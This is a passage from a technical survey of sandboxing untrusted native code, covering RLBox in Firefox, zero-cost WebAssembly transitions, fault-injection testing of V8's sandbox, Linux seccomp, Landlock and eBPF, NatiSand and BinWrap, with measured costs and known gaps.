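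Shared memory creates another problem, the double fetch. Firefox might read a row number from sandbox memory, check it, and then read it again to calculate where the row goes. If another sandbox thread changes the number between the two reads, Firefox uses a number it never checked. RLBox can copy a value into Firefox's memory before checking it, and its `freeze` function detects changes to a value that Firefox must read several times. Narayan and colleagues acknowledge that programmers can still miss a double fetch.

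RLBox also has a function that removes the taint without a check. Programmers can use it to convert an application step by step. It is safe for some data, such as pixel bytes that Firefox only displays, but leaving calls to it in place for lengths or pointers is dangerous. RLBox's threat model assumes that the validators are correct and excludes side channels, through which an attacker infers secrets from effects such as timing.

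### Porting six libraries

RLBox's developers used it to isolate six libraries in a research version of Firefox. It automatically generated 607 lines of connecting code, handled 297 pointer conversions and added 138 bounds checks. It also identified 100 places where Firefox needed to validate data, for which the developers wrote 35 different validators.

| Library's job | Working days | Lines in Firefox before | Lines after | Validators |
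|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG images | Not measured | 720 | 1,058 | 11 |
| PNG images | Not measured | 847 | 1,317 | 14 |
| Decompression (zlib) | 1 | 649 | 757 | 3 |
| Theora video | 3 | 220 | 297 | 3 |
| VPX video | 3 | 286 | 368 | 2 |
| Vorbis audio | 2 | 328 | 395 | 2 |

Validators averaged two to four lines, but the team found them the hardest part because writing one requires knowing what the surrounding code relies on. The paper reports that the code grew by an average of about 180 lines, or 25%, but the counts in its table work out to 190 lines and 37%. The two image decoders needed the most work, and the measured days exclude them because the team ported them while still building RLBox. The figures come from RLBox's inventors, so other programmers may need longer.

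### What isolation cost in the research version

The research version used an adapted version of NaCl for SFI. On 11 websites, pages took 3% longer to load, and peak memory use in the renderer rose by 25%. The extra memory was temporary, since Firefox can discard a sandbox after decoding. Putting the libraries in separate processes rather than using SFI slowed page loading by 13%, even after careful tuning.

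The decoders slowed down more than whole pages did. PNG decoding took between 2% and 49% longer with SFI, depending on the image's size and compression. Most JPEGs took 23% to 32% longer to decode. Highly compressed ones took about 80% longer, but this added less than 1.5 milliseconds per image. The overhead would slow a tool server that only converts pictures more than a browser that spends much of its time waiting for the network.

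Narayan and colleagues also tried RLBox on a Node.js add-on, the password-hashing module bcrypt. Isolating its C library took about two hours and 75 new or changed lines, and reduced hashing throughput by 27%. They left the C++ code that connects the library to JavaScript outside the sandbox, where a bug would still endanger the whole process.

If several users shared a sandbox, an attack through one user's image could affect the other users' images. The research version therefore created a separate sandbox for each combination of renderer, library, content type and website of origin. Starting one took about a millisecond, and each used 1.6 MB on average. A tool server could similarly use a fresh sandbox for each user.

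### What Firefox isolates now

The production version of RLBox uses Wasm because NaCl was already obsolete. It first isolated Graphite, a library that arranges the letters of certain fonts, in Firefox 74 for Linux and Firefox 75 for Mac, both released in 2020. According to UC San Diego, where much of the team worked, RLBox then shipped on all Firefox platforms. Rashid (2021) reported that release that December in *New Firefox Sandbox Isolates Third-Party Libraries*.

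Mozilla's *RLBox sandboxing*, part of Firefox's source documentation, lists six sandboxed libraries: graphite, ogg (a container format for audio and video), hunspell (spell checking), expat (XML files), woff2 (compressed web fonts) and soundtouch (audio processing). None of the six libraries in the research evaluation is on the list. The image decoders, which took the most work to port and slowed down the most, are still not sandboxed this way, so the measurements above do not apply to the Firefox that people use.

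Firefox still uses Gobi's approach of compiling through wasm2c, although Gobi's developers expected better tools to make it unnecessary. One weakness they identified was that wasm2c did not keep the sandbox's base address in a dedicated register. Mozilla's build rules now enable by default an option called Segue, which keeps that address in an x86 segment register.

Firefox links the libraries as ordinary native code, without isolation, on big-endian processors and in builds whose makers opt out. In these builds, the tainted types remain in the source, but an overflow in a font library can corrupt the whole process.

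### The cost of crossing the boundary

A call into the sandbox has more overhead than an ordinary function call because sandboxed code can't be trusted to follow the rules by which compiled functions share the processor's registers. One rule is that a function must restore certain registers before it returns. Suppose Firefox keeps the address of its screen buffer in one of them while it calls the font library. A hijacked library could return with a different address in that register, and Firefox would copy the finished text wherever the attacker chose. The library could also read secrets that Firefox had left in other registers.

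Most SFI systems guard against this with extra code on both sides of the call. This code saves the host's registers, clears any that might hold secrets, switches to a separate stack, and undoes all of this on return. It is hard to write, and mistakes in it have led to escapes from NaCl and data leaks. It also slows down libraries that the host calls often. Firefox calls the JPEG library for each row of an image, and the number of calls to the font library grows with the number of characters on the page.

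Kolosick, Narayan and colleagues (2021), in *Isolation Without Taxation*, showed that the extra code is unnecessary if the sandboxed code meets certain conditions:

- Every function restores the registers that it is supposed to restore.
- A function always returns to its caller.
- A call through a function pointer reaches the start of a function that expects those arguments.
- A function reads and writes only its own part of the stack.
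- A function never reads a register or stack position before a value has been put there for it.

The last condition prevents leaks, because the library cannot use data that Firefox left behind. Wasm's rules are strict enough that a correct compiler produces code that meets all five conditions. A call into the sandbox can then be almost an ordinary function call, which the paper terms a zero-cost transition.

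The team changed Lucet, a Wasm compiler and runtime, to use such calls, and timed a function that only adds two numbers:

| Method | Direct call | Call through a pointer | Callback to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary C without a sandbox | 1 ns | 56 ns | 56 ns |
| Lucet's original method | Not supported | 1,137 ns | Not supported |
| Optimised saving and clearing | 120 ns | 209 ns | 172 ns |
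| Zero-cost transition | 7 ns | 66 ns | 67 ns |

The remaining gap between ordinary C and the zero-cost version exists because Lucet optimised code less well than the compiler used for the C version. Nearly all of the speedup over the optimised method comes from leaving the registers alone, as switching stacks took almost no time.

In a test that redrew a page of text ten times in Firefox, Lucet's original transition method took 8,173 milliseconds, the optimised one 2,246 and the zero-cost one 2,032. The saving over the original method allowed Mozilla to ship the isolated Graphite library. Without a sandbox, the test took 1,116 milliseconds, so the sandboxed version took 82% longer even with zero-cost transitions. Most of the remaining overhead came from the machine code that Lucet generated for the library. For images, the benefit of faster transitions depended on width, because the library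 does more work per call on a wide row. The optimised method took up to 29.7% longer than zero-cost transitions on narrow pictures of a single colour, but only about 4.5% longer on narrow pictures with more detail.

Without the protective code, the compiler has to get the conditions right. To avoid relying on the compiler, Kolosick and colleagues wrote VeriZero, a program that checks the finished machine code, and proved that code that passes is safe to call directly. VeriZero accepted 13 real binaries, taking 2 to 19 seconds each, and caught all nine bugs the team planted to test it.

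### Testing the boundary by injecting faults

Bars and colleagues built SbxBrk to test how well a host handles false values from a sandbox. Ordinary fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs, is poorly suited to this because it is designed to find the first bug that lets an attacker in. SbxBrk is designed to find ways out of the sandbox for an attacker who already controls everything inside it.

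The only system tested was the heap sandbox in V8, the JavaScript engine used by Chrome and Node.js. This sandbox is a 1 TiB region that holds most JavaScript objects. References between these objects are 40-bit offsets from the region's start, which cannot point outside it because 2⁴⁰ bytes is 1 TiB. References to sensitive data outside the region are indexes into a protected table. The design limits the damage from bugs in V8 itself, but it does not confine native add-ons, whose C++ code runs outside the heap sandbox.

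SbxBrk works on the reads through which V8's trusted code takes data from the sandbox:

1. When the researchers build V8, a compiler extension adds a check before each read that might concern sandbox memory. A change to V8's assembler does the same for machine code that V8 generates while it runs.
2. V8 runs a JavaScript file from a fixed collection. At each marked read, the added code tests whether the address lies in the sandbox.
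3. If it does, SbxBrk flips some of the bits stored there, or none, and lets the read continue. The altered value stays in memory.
4. If the change makes V8 execute code that earlier runs had not reached, SbxBrk keeps it and tries variations.

A fault counts as a security bug if it leads V8 to corrupt memory outside the sandbox. Out-of-range reads do not count, in line with Google's rules for V8.

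For comparison, the researchers modified Fuzzilli, Google's fuzzer for JavaScript engines, so that it could overwrite sandbox memory. In ten runs of three days each, it found one bug, while SbxBrk found that one and five others. Further runs brought the total to 19, of which Google fixed 17 and marked two as duplicates of known bugs. (The paper's text speaks of ten further bugs, but its list has 13.)

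Several of the bugs were double fetches. One sorting function read an array's length at the start and later read its size in bytes to reserve a temporary buffer outside the sandbox. An attacker who changed the array between the two reads could make V8 sort more elements than the buffer held and write past its end. In other cases, V8 accepted an impossible text length, and a calculation based on it wrapped around, much like the row calculation in png-img. In four bugs, V8 read a value that should have been one of a few fixed options and had no code to handle any other value.

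One bug appeared only when the researchers compiled V8 without optimisation. The source code stored a table position in the sandbox and used it immediately. An optimising compiler would probably keep the position in a register, where the attacker could not change it, but the unoptimised build read it back from the sandbox. When Bars and colleagues compared two compiler versions six months apart, 2.84% of the source lines that read memory produced a different number of reads. Changing the compiler can therefore introduce a double fetch even if the source stays the same.

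All these bugs were in trusted code that used what it read without adequate checks, and none required a reference outside the sandbox. The same can happen when a tool server isolates its PNG decoder with Wasm. If the server reads the picture's width and height from the decoder's memory, it should copy each number once and check the copies against sensible limits. It should also check that width × height × bytes per pixel does not overflow and matches the amount of data returned. The server should finish these checks before it reserves memory or passes the picture to another library.

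RLBox's tainted types would catch many omissions of this kind, because the compiler rejects a program that uses an unchecked value, but they can't detect a validator that enforces the wrong limit. Bars and colleagues suggest RLBox as a future target for fault injection but did not test it, so the 19 bugs they found can't be used to estimate how many errors remain in Firefox's validators.

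## Kernel limits on files, network and system calls

Every system call goes through the kernel, so the kernel can enforce limits that native code cannot bypass. Linux has three mechanisms for giving a thread or process fewer rights than the user who runs it: seccomp, Landlock, and eBPF programs attached to security hooks. *NatiSand* (Abbadini, Facchinetti and colleagues, 2023) combines all three to confine native code that JavaScript programs call.

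### How a seccomp filter decides

A seccomp filter is a small program that a thread hands to the kernel. The kernel then runs the filter before carrying out each system call the thread makes. The filter receives the system call's number and the values of its arguments. It can let the call go ahead, make it fail with an error, or end the process.

The original version of seccomp allowed only four system calls: exiting, returning from a signal, and reading from or writing to files that were already open. A PNG decoder could just about work if the tool server opened the picture beforehand and gave the decoder all the memory it needed, but Node.js could not. Filters, added in 2012, let each program have its own list of allowed calls. Their main purpose is to protect the kernel, whose system calls may contain bugs. If a component can make fewer calls, an attacker who controls it has fewer bugs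 to try.

A filter can also test arguments that are plain numbers. For example, programs call `mmap` both to get private memory and to share memory with other processes. A flag in the arguments distinguishes the two uses, so a filter can allow private memory and refuse shared memory.

Files are harder to restrict. Even a system call list tailored to one decoder, like BinWrap's, must allow the call for opening files if the decoder needs a single font file. The decoder can then open any file that Alice can.

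### Why a filter cannot check a file name

When a program opens a file with the call `openat`, it does not pass the file's name itself. It passes a pointer, which is the address in its own memory where the name begins. A seccomp filter sees only that address. If filters could follow the pointer and read the name, a malicious decoder could still get past the check:

1. One of the decoder's threads stores the path of a picture in memory and calls `openat` with its address.
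2. The filter reads the path and approves it.
3. Another thread overwrites the path with that of Alice's login key.
4. The kernel reads the path from the same address and opens the key.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It has the same cause as the double fetches in V8. Linux avoids it by not letting seccomp filters follow pointers. This also prevents filters from checking the destination of a network connection, because a program passes that address through a pointer.

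The safe way is to check a copy of the path that the decoder cannot change. The kernel copies the path into its own memory, finds the file, and then reaches a security hook, a fixed place in its code where a security module can refuse the operation. The kernel therefore opens the same file it checked. Landlock uses these hooks, and eBPF programs can too.

### How a program restricts itself with Landlock

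Landlock is a security module that any program can use on itself, without administrator rights. According to its documentation, Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, a program sets up a sandbox in four steps:

1. It lists the kinds of action it wants to control, such as reading files or opening TCP connections. Landlock will deny these unless a rule allows them, and will generally leave other actions alone.
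2. It adds rules. A file rule names a directory and the actions allowed on everything below it. The image converter might get permission to read and execute files in `/usr`, read the picture folder and write to an output folder.
3. It gives up the ability to gain extra privileges by starting programs that run with another user's rights.
4. It applies the rules to itself.

The rules then bind the thread and every thread or process that it starts later. Nobody can remove them, but the thread can add further sets of rules, up to a total of 16 layers. Landlock allows an action a on a path p only if

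for every layer L, some rule in L covers p and allows a

and the system's ordinary permissions must allow the action as well. Because every layer has to agree, a new one can only take rights away. If the tool server restricts itself to the picture folder, a decoder that adds a layer allowing all of `/home` gains nothing. Seccomp filters also pass to child processes and stay in force.

Landlock checks read and write access when a program opens a file, so files already open when the sandbox starts remain usable. A server can therefore open one picture and then give up access to all others. But the server must also close anything already open that the component should not have.

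Salaün recommends that programs check which Landlock features the kernel supports and use those. The sample code in the documentation continues without a sandbox if the kernel lacks Landlock or has it disabled. This best-effort approach makes sense for a program protecting itself against its own bugs, but a host that relies on Landlock to contain a hostile component should refuse to start the component if Landlock is unavailable.

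### What eBPF adds

eBPF lets a privileged user load small programs into a running kernel. The kernel first verifies that a program is safe to run, then compiles it and runs it each time execution reaches the hook to which it is attached. The program can keep data in tables called maps, which other eBPF programs and ordinary applications can also use.

An eBPF program attached to a security hook can apply rules that Landlock lacks. For instance, it can check a new connection's IP address and port against a map of permitted destinations. However, loading these programs requires special privileges, and child processes do not inherit their restrictions automatically.

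### How NatiSand assigns native code to restricted threads

NatiSand is built into Deno, whose own permissions restrict JavaScript but not the native code it calls. The developers chose Deno over Node.js because Deno gives JavaScript no access to the system unless the user grants it.

NatiSand's policy is a JSON file in which each entry sets the permissions of one program, library or library function. When Deno starts, NatiSand does the following:

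1. It reads the policy and prepares the seccomp filters.
2. It loads its eBPF programs and maps into the kernel, then drops the privileges it needed for this.
3. It creates one thread for each entry. The thread applies its own Landlock rules and seccomp filter, and NatiSand records in an eBPF map which policy governs the thread.
4. It parks the threads in a pool, so that later calls do not have to wait for this set-up.

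When the application asks Deno to run native code, NatiSand intercepts the request, finds the code's absolute path and picks the most specific matching rule, so a rule for one function takes precedence over a rule for its whole library. Using absolute paths prevents an attacker from obtaining another program's permissions through a symbolic link (a file that points to another).

The chosen thread in the pool then starts a new process for a program or a new thread for a library. Both inherit the Landlock and seccomp restrictions. For the eBPF rules, NatiSand attaches another eBPF program where the kernel creates a process or thread. It copies the parent's policy to the child in the map and removes the entry when the child exits.

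V8, which Deno also uses, can bypass NatiSand's sandbox by calling optimised native functions in nanoseconds without going through Deno. Developers can turn this shortcut off so that NatiSand handles every native call, or leave it on and wrap the functions they want to confine in a new call, `Deno.nativeCall()`. Leaving it on is faster, but any function they forget to wrap may run without a sandbox.

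### The rules for files, communication and network

Native code under NatiSand starts with no access to files, the network or other programs' communication channels. The developer has to grant each permission.

For files, the policy has separate lists for reading, writing and executing, and NatiSand turns them into Landlock rules.

Inter-process communication (IPC) takes more work to restrict because Linux has many forms of it. A program and its child processes can exchange data through unnamed pipes or pairs of sockets that the children inherit. NatiSand does not restrict these because they are not visible to other programs. It blocks the channels that any program on the machine might use: named pipes, message queues, semaphores, shared memory, signals and named UNIX sockets (connection points for programs on the same machine). A hijacked decoder could otherwise use one of these channels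 to get a more privileged service to act for it.

Seccomp can block most forms of inter-process communication by system call number or by a flag. It can't block UNIX socket connections this way, because `connect` is also used for internet connections and the address type is behind a pointer, which seccomp can't follow. The arguments of the call that opens a file also don't indicate whether the file is a named pipe. NatiSand uses eBPF programs for these cases.

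The policy can forbid all network access, allow particular hosts and ports, or allow everything. eBPF programs check the policy whenever native code creates a socket, connects it to an address, or binds it to a local address to receive connections. They also refuse other types of network socket, such as Bluetooth.

The NatiSand paper lists no check on sending data. A program that uses UDP, a protocol without fixed connections, can specify a new destination with each message without calling `connect`. Native code that is allowed to create a UDP socket therefore seems able to send data to hosts that aren't on NatiSand's permitted list. Landlock's more recent UDP rules explicitly cover messages that specify their own destination.

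If one mechanism allows an operation and another denies it, the kernel blocks it. For example, Landlock may allow a program to write to a folder while seccomp still stops it from creating a named pipe there.

### A policy for curl

Abbadini and colleagues illustrate the format with a policy for curl, a command-line program that downloads files:

| Field | Value in the example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
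| `name` | `/usr/bin/curl` | Applies the entry whenever the application runs this program |
| `type` | `executable` | Marks it as a program rather than a library or function |
| `fs.read` | curl itself and the files it needs | Allows reading these files |
| `fs.write` | `response.json` | Allows writing to this one file in the application's working folder |
| `fs.exec` | curl itself and its libraries | Allows running this code |
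| `ipc.socket` | `true` | Allows UNIX sockets, while the other five forms of IPC stay blocked |
| `net.name` | `https://www.example.com` | Allows connections to this host |
| `net.ports` | `443` | Limits those connections to the usual port for encrypted web traffic |

Only `name` is required, and an entry with nothing else grants no permissions. As a shortcut, a developer can write `true` instead of a list, which allows access to the whole file system or every network address.

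People rarely write such policies by hand because the list of readable files is long even for a simple task. To fetch and print one web page, curl needs 14 entries, including the system's time zone, its list of user accounts, the settings for looking up host names, the certificates for encrypted connections and a whole directory of shared libraries.

A tool that comes with NatiSand generates the policy by observing test runs. It finds the libraries a program depends on and traces its system calls to see which files it opens. For IPC, it runs NatiSand's checks in a mode that records violations. Other eBPF programs record the host names and addresses that the tested program contacts.

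The kernel receives an IP address, not a host name, and a site's address can change. Abbadini and colleagues therefore propose watching the program's name lookups and updating the list of permitted addresses to match. Even then, curl could reach any other website that shares the permitted address and port.

The policy the tool generates depends on the tests. If they miss a feature, NatiSand will block it in use. If the code is malicious, the policy will allow the harmful actions it took during the tests, so Abbadini and colleagues warn against trusting a policy generated from such code. Mir's loading step has the same weakness.

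### Attacks that NatiSand stopped

Abbadini and colleagues collected 32 known vulnerabilities in native code that popular JavaScript packages use. They classified 25 as allowing an attacker to run arbitrary code, four to overwrite files and three to read files. Half are in separate programs, such as ImageMagick and Git, and half in shared libraries, such as SQLite and libjpeg-turbo.

For each of the 32 attacks, the team checked that a published exploit worked on the vulnerable version and that an attacker could trigger it through the JavaScript package. They then generated a policy with their tool and repeated the attack with NatiSand switched on. Every attack failed, and the applications still handled normal requests. The team did not have to change the applications or the packages.

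One of the vulnerabilities is a memory error in FFmpeg, a video converter, that a crafted MP4 file can trigger. NatiSand stops the hijacked converter from opening confidential files, giving the attacker a remote command line, contacting privileged services or sending data to hosts the policy does not allow, but it does not prevent the memory error itself.

The result is encouraging, but the researchers chose which vulnerabilities to test, so it does not show what share of all such vulnerabilities NatiSand would protect against. The exploits were public and presumably written without NatiSand in mind. An attacker who knows the policy could look for harmful actions that it permits, such as overwriting a file that the component is allowed to write.

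### The cost compared with other sandboxes

The team timed 17 common Linux programs started from Deno with no sandbox, with NatiSand, and with two sandboxes from Google. Minijail is part of ChromeOS and Android, and Sandbox2 is a C++ library. These are five of the programs, with times as multiples of the time without a sandbox:

| Program | No sandbox | NatiSand | Minijail | Sandbox2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
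| b2sum | 2.37 ms | 2.88 | 7.19 | 9.37 |
| ls | 4.75 ms | 1.76 | 3.72 | 4.68 |
| sort | 14.37 ms | 1.43 | 1.44 | 1.77 |
| wget | 53.24 ms | 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.42 |
| curl | 81.27 ms | 1.16 | 1.23 | 1.24 |

Most of the overhead comes from starting the sandbox, so it matters less the longer a program runs. For b2sum, which computes checksums, NatiSand added about 4.5 milliseconds, against roughly 15 for Minijail and 20 for Sandbox2. In three small web services that sharpened images or recognised text, responses took about 5 to 10 milliseconds less with NatiSand than with Minijail or Sandbox2.

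For libraries, the comparison was with versions compiled to WebAssembly:

| Operation | No sandbox | NatiSand | Wasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an XML file (libxml2) | 9.33 µs | 2.51 | 8.96 |
| Verify a PNG signature (libpng) | 11.58 µs | 9.61 | 13.34 |
| Read PNG metadata (libpng) | 28.33 µs | 9.39 | 12.63 |
| Open a database (SQLite) | 63.62 µs | 1.54 | 5.68 |
| Create an audio track (Opus) | 203.72 µs | 1.64 | 1.70 |

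The PNG operations slowed down most under NatiSand, but reading the metadata still took only about 0.27 milliseconds. Neither PNG test decoded a picture. Decoding would take longer, so the fixed overhead would probably be less noticeable.

NatiSand was faster than Wasm in all eight library tests, but unlike Wasm it does not isolate a library's memory.

Abbadini and colleagues also argue that their system, NatiSand, is easier to use because it needs only one policy file. With Minijail or Sandbox2, developers have to change the application and understand several kernel mechanisms. With Wasm, they need a version of the library that compiles to it, and the application itself has to move data across the sandbox boundary. The paper supports these points by describing the work involved, not by studying developers.

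### Shared libraries still share the host's memory

NatiSand runs programs as separate processes, but it runs a shared library in a restricted thread inside the Deno process. If the PNG decoder ran as a shared library, NatiSand could stop it from opening Alice's keys, but not from reading or corrupting the application's memory.

Abbadini and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining NatiSand with a system that isolates memory, such as RLBox or BinWrap. The shared memory also weakens file protection. An attacker who runs code in the restricted thread can overwrite a return address or function pointer belonging to one of Deno's unrestricted threads, and that thread might then open the forbidden file. According to the Landlock documentation, threads are not security boundaries. Half of the 32 vulnerabilities in the paper's tests were in libraries, but the tests did not include an attack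 of this kind.

A host can avoid the problem by running the library in a separate process and restricting that process. A local MCP server is already a subprocess, so its client could apply Landlock rules and a seccomp filter just before starting it.

Even a separate process depends on the kernel. NatiSand uses seccomp to block only system calls related to IPC, so the component can still make most others. A kernel bug in one of them could let an attacker escape from Landlock and eBPF as well. A filter that allows only the calls the component needs would reduce this risk.

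### What Landlock covers in current kernels

Landlock entered Linux in version 5.13, in 2021, and could restrict only files when NatiSand was written. NatiSand therefore had to use seccomp and eBPF for everything else. Phoronix's *Landlock Access Controls Extended To Networking With Linux 6.7* reports the first network rules, which cover TCP. Limits on one kind of UNIX socket followed among the changes for Linux 6.12, according to Larabel, in *Landlock Sandboxing Now Supports More Controls Around Unix Sockets*. The documentation that Salaün wrote for Linux 7.2, dated June 2026, adds UDP. Together with the later documentation, it gives this picture:

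| Resource | What Landlock can restrict in Linux 7.2 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Reading, writing, executing, creating, deleting, moving and shortening them | Looking up a file's size and dates, or changing its permissions or owner |
| Network | TCP and UDP, by port number | The choice of host, and other protocols |
| UNIX sockets | New connections to sockets created outside the sandbox | Connections that already exist |
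| Signals | Signals to processes outside the sandbox | Signals to other threads of the same process |
| Devices | Control commands on devices opened after the sandbox starts | Devices that were already open |

Landlock cannot stop a hostile decoder in the image converter from changing the permissions on Alice's login keys. Other users of the machine could then read the keys if they have access to the folders that contain them. A seccomp filter can prevent this by refusing the system calls that change permissions.

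Port rules are also much weaker than a list of allowed hosts. If the converter may connect to port 443 to download pictures, it can send Alice's pictures to any server that accepts connections on that port. NatiSand's eBPF check on the destination address is still needed to prevent this.

Landlock's TCP rules don't cover related protocols such as Multipath TCP, which can spread one connection over several network links. Early versions did block them, but Landlock's developers treated this as a mistake and corrected it. Multipath TCP can fall back to ordinary TCP when the other side doesn't support it, so a component could use it to get around a port rule. A seccomp filter can block Multipath TCP because the protocol is passed as a plain number in the call that creates a socket.

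Salaün's October 2026 documentation describes two further Landlock controls. One limits the use of Linux capabilities, which are separate pieces of the administrator's power. The other limits namespaces, which give a process its own view of resources such as the network or the file system. An ordinary process can create a user namespace and receive every capability inside it, which exposes parts of the kernel that it could not otherwise reach. Landlock can now block both the creation of the namespace and the use of those capabilities.

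Salaün was still asking other kernel developers to review the patches for these controls on 26 July 2026. Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 7.3 Is Out with New FailFS, Scheduler Changes, and More* mentions additional Landlock features in version 7.3, released in October 2026, but doesn't name them, so it is unclear whether that release includes the new controls. Many machines will run older kernels for years, where a Landlock sandbox will enforce less than the current documentation describes.

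## Protecting both halves of a native add-on with BinWrap

BinWrap, which Christou and colleagues built for Node.js, covers both halves of a native add-on while keeping the add-on inside the Node.js process. By contrast, NatiSand does not keep a shared library out of its host's memory, and Mir cannot restrict compiled code.

BinWrap uses Mir for the JavaScript half. It runs the compiled half in a separate thread with a seccomp filter and no access to the memory where Node.js keeps its data. This memory restriction relies on memory protection keys, a processor feature that lets each thread switch its access to groups of memory pages without calling the kernel.

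### How memory protection keys work

The processor manages memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. A page table records whether the process may read, write or execute each page. All threads of a process share this table, and only the kernel can change it. Protection keys add a second check, whose result can differ between threads.

As the Linux kernel documentation's *Memory Protection Keys* page explains, each entry in the page table holds a four-bit key, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible keys. A 32-bit register called PKRU holds two bits for each key. The access-disable bit (AD) blocks reading and writing, and the write-disable bit (WD) blocks only writing. For a page with key k:

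- a thread can read if the page table allows reading and AD(k) = 0
- a thread can write if the page table allows writing, AD(k) = 0 and WD(k) = 0

Each thread has its own value for the register. Suppose Node's memory has key 1 and the PNG decoder's memory has key 0. The thread that runs JavaScript has zeros for both keys, so it can use all of this memory. The decoder's thread has AD(1) = 1, so if an overflow in the decoder reaches one of Node's pages, the processor blocks the write, even though both threads use the same addresses and page table.

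A thread changes its register with a single instruction, WRPKRU. Vahldiek-Oberwagner, Elnikety and colleagues (2018) report in *ERIM* that it takes 11 to 260 clock cycles, or at most a tenth of a microsecond on their 2.6 GHz processor. But any code in the process can use this instruction, so a hijacked decoder could give itself access to everything. A system based on protection keys has to prevent that by other means.

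On Intel processors, the keys also don't restrict execution, so a thread can run code in a page it cannot read. The keys alone therefore don't stop a hijacked decoder from jumping into Node's own code.

The Linux kernel documentation lists Intel server processors since the Skylake generation and Intel desktop and laptop processors since the eleventh generation. This list seems incomplete, because Christou and colleagues used a tenth-generation desktop processor. A newer version adds some Arm processors, which have only eight keys but also apply them to execution.

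### What happens at installation

BinWrap prepares the compiled half when a developer installs the package:

1. It compiles the add-on and analyses the resulting binary to find the system calls and the Node.js functions that the add-on needs.
2. It generates a small wrapper library with one entry for each function that the add-on uses from Node.js, V8 or the system libraries.
3. It links the add-on to this library and to a modified version of NAN, its interface to JavaScript, which contains a seccomp filter made for this add-on.

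BinWrap has to repeat these steps whenever the add-on's code changes.

### One call to the PNG decoder

Suppose the image converter opens a picture with png-img:

1. The package's JavaScript file calls the compiled `PngImg` function, which Mir's permission list allows.
2. NAN would normally run the C++ function in the thread that runs JavaScript. BinWrap's version hands it to the add-on's restricted thread, and the JavaScript thread waits. On the first call, BinWrap creates the restricted thread, which gives up its access to Node's memory and installs the seccomp filter.
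3. The decoder runs. It can use its own code and data and the memory it has reserved, but not the memory that V8 manages, which holds the application's JavaScript objects.
4. The decoder needs Node.js for some tasks, such as creating a JavaScript object for the finished picture. It calls an entry in the wrapper library, which jumps to the real Node.js function. That function first switches on access to Node's memory. It switches access off again before it returns to the decoder.
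5. When the decoder finishes, the restricted thread wakes the JavaScript thread, which carries on with the result.

BinWrap needs a separate thread because seccomp filters are permanent. If the JavaScript thread installed the decoder's filter, the rest of the application would remain restricted by it. For the same reason, two add-ons with different filters can't share a thread.

The Node.js functions in step 4 act as gateways. Christou and colleagues identified 122 functions in Node.js and V8 that an add-on can reach through NAN, and modified all of them. The add-ons they tested used fewer than half of them.

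These functions can also call one another. If an inner function removed access when it finished, the outer one would fail partway through. Each gateway therefore records the thread's access rights when it starts and removes access at the end only if the thread lacked it before. Node.js functions may also leave private data on the stack, where the decoder could later read it. The restricted thread overwrites that part of the stack with zeros before the decoder continues.

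### Why BinWrap hides addresses

The gateways have to use WRPKRU, so Node's code contains the instruction that unlocks its memory. XRSTOR, which restores saved processor state, can also change the register. BinWrap has to keep a hijacked decoder from reaching either instruction.

BinWrap scans the add-on's own binary for these instructions. The compiler would not normally put them there, but the same bytes can occur by chance inside a longer instruction or across the border between two instructions. If BinWrap finds such a case, it can change the source so that the compiler produces different bytes. Christou and colleagues found none in the 500 most popular native modules, but Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues found 1,213 occurrences in the code of 204,370 Linux binaries, or about six per thousand binaries.

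BinWrap leaves the instructions in Node.js and the system libraries in place and relies on the decoder being unable to find them. Linux loads this code at different addresses on each run, and the wrapper library hides those addresses from the decoder. Each entry in the library consists of two instructions, one that loads the address of the real function and one that jumps to it. BinWrap puts these entries in execute-only pages, so the decoder can run them but cannot read the addresses they contain.

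Hiding an instruction's address is a weaker defence than leaving the instruction out. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues reject address randomisation as a basis for strong memory isolation because researchers have shown several ways to find the hidden addresses. BinWrap stops attackers from reading an address from the wrapper, which is the most direct way, but one leak elsewhere could help them find the code that unlocks Node's memory. Arm's keys could in principle block jumps into Node's code directly, but nobody seems to have built BinWrap for them.

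### How the analysis finds system calls

C++ code rarely makes system calls directly. A program that prints text calls the C library's `printf`, which eventually asks the kernel to write. BinWrap therefore looks at binaries instead of source code, using a tool called sysfilter:

1. Sysfilter finds all the shared libraries that the add-on loads, including libraries that other libraries need.
2. It builds a graph of which functions may call which others. Where it cannot tell which function a call will reach, it includes all the plausible ones.
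3. For each system call instruction that the add-on might reach, it works backwards through the code to find which system call number the program could pass to the kernel.

This analysis errs on the side of allowing too much, so the filter should permit every system call the add-on needs but will also permit some it never makes.

BinWrap then does the same for the Node.js functions that the add-on uses. Creating a V8 object to hold a C++ pointer, for example, can lead to `brk`, a system call that requests more memory. The gateways run in the restricted thread, so its filter must allow their system calls too. But the kernel applies the filter to the whole thread and cannot distinguish Node.js's calls from the decoder's, so an attacker who controls the decoder can also make any call that the filter allows for Node.js.

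If A is the set of calls that the add-on needs and N the set that Node's functions need, the size of the combined set is

|A ∪ N| = |A| + |N \ A|

In the 20 add-ons that Christou and colleagues analysed, N was always the same 62 calls. The add-ons already needed many of these, so Node.js added between 2 and 35 new ones. The smallest total was 82, for node-delta, a module that compresses data by storing differences. It needed 47 calls itself, and Node.js added 35. The largest total was 114, for the networking library ZeroMQ, which needed 112 itself and got only two more from Node.js. The total for png-img was 93.

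For most of the add-ons, BinWrap could block about two thirds of all Linux system calls. That still leaves many calls available to a hijacked decoder, and a module that only compresses data should need far fewer than 47.

### System calls that could break the memory boundary

Some system calls would let the restricted thread get around the protection keys. BinWrap limits these with rules of its own, even if the analysis finds that an add-on uses them:

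| Kind of call | Danger to the boundary | BinWrap's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Memory mapping and protection | Could replace protected pages or add new executable code | Refuses calls that target protected memory, create executable memory or move executable pages |
| Page-fault handling (`userfaultfd`) | Could allow writes to protected memory | Refuses the call |
| Execution settings (`personality`) | Could make all newly reserved memory executable | Refuses the call |
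| Starting processes (`fork`, `execve`) | A crash dump of the new process could reveal Node's memory | Refuses both calls and turns off crash dumps |
| Thread settings | Could move a thread's private storage | Refuses the calls |
| Return from a signal handler | Restores the PKRU register from a copy on the stack | Bans system call instructions in the add-on's own code |

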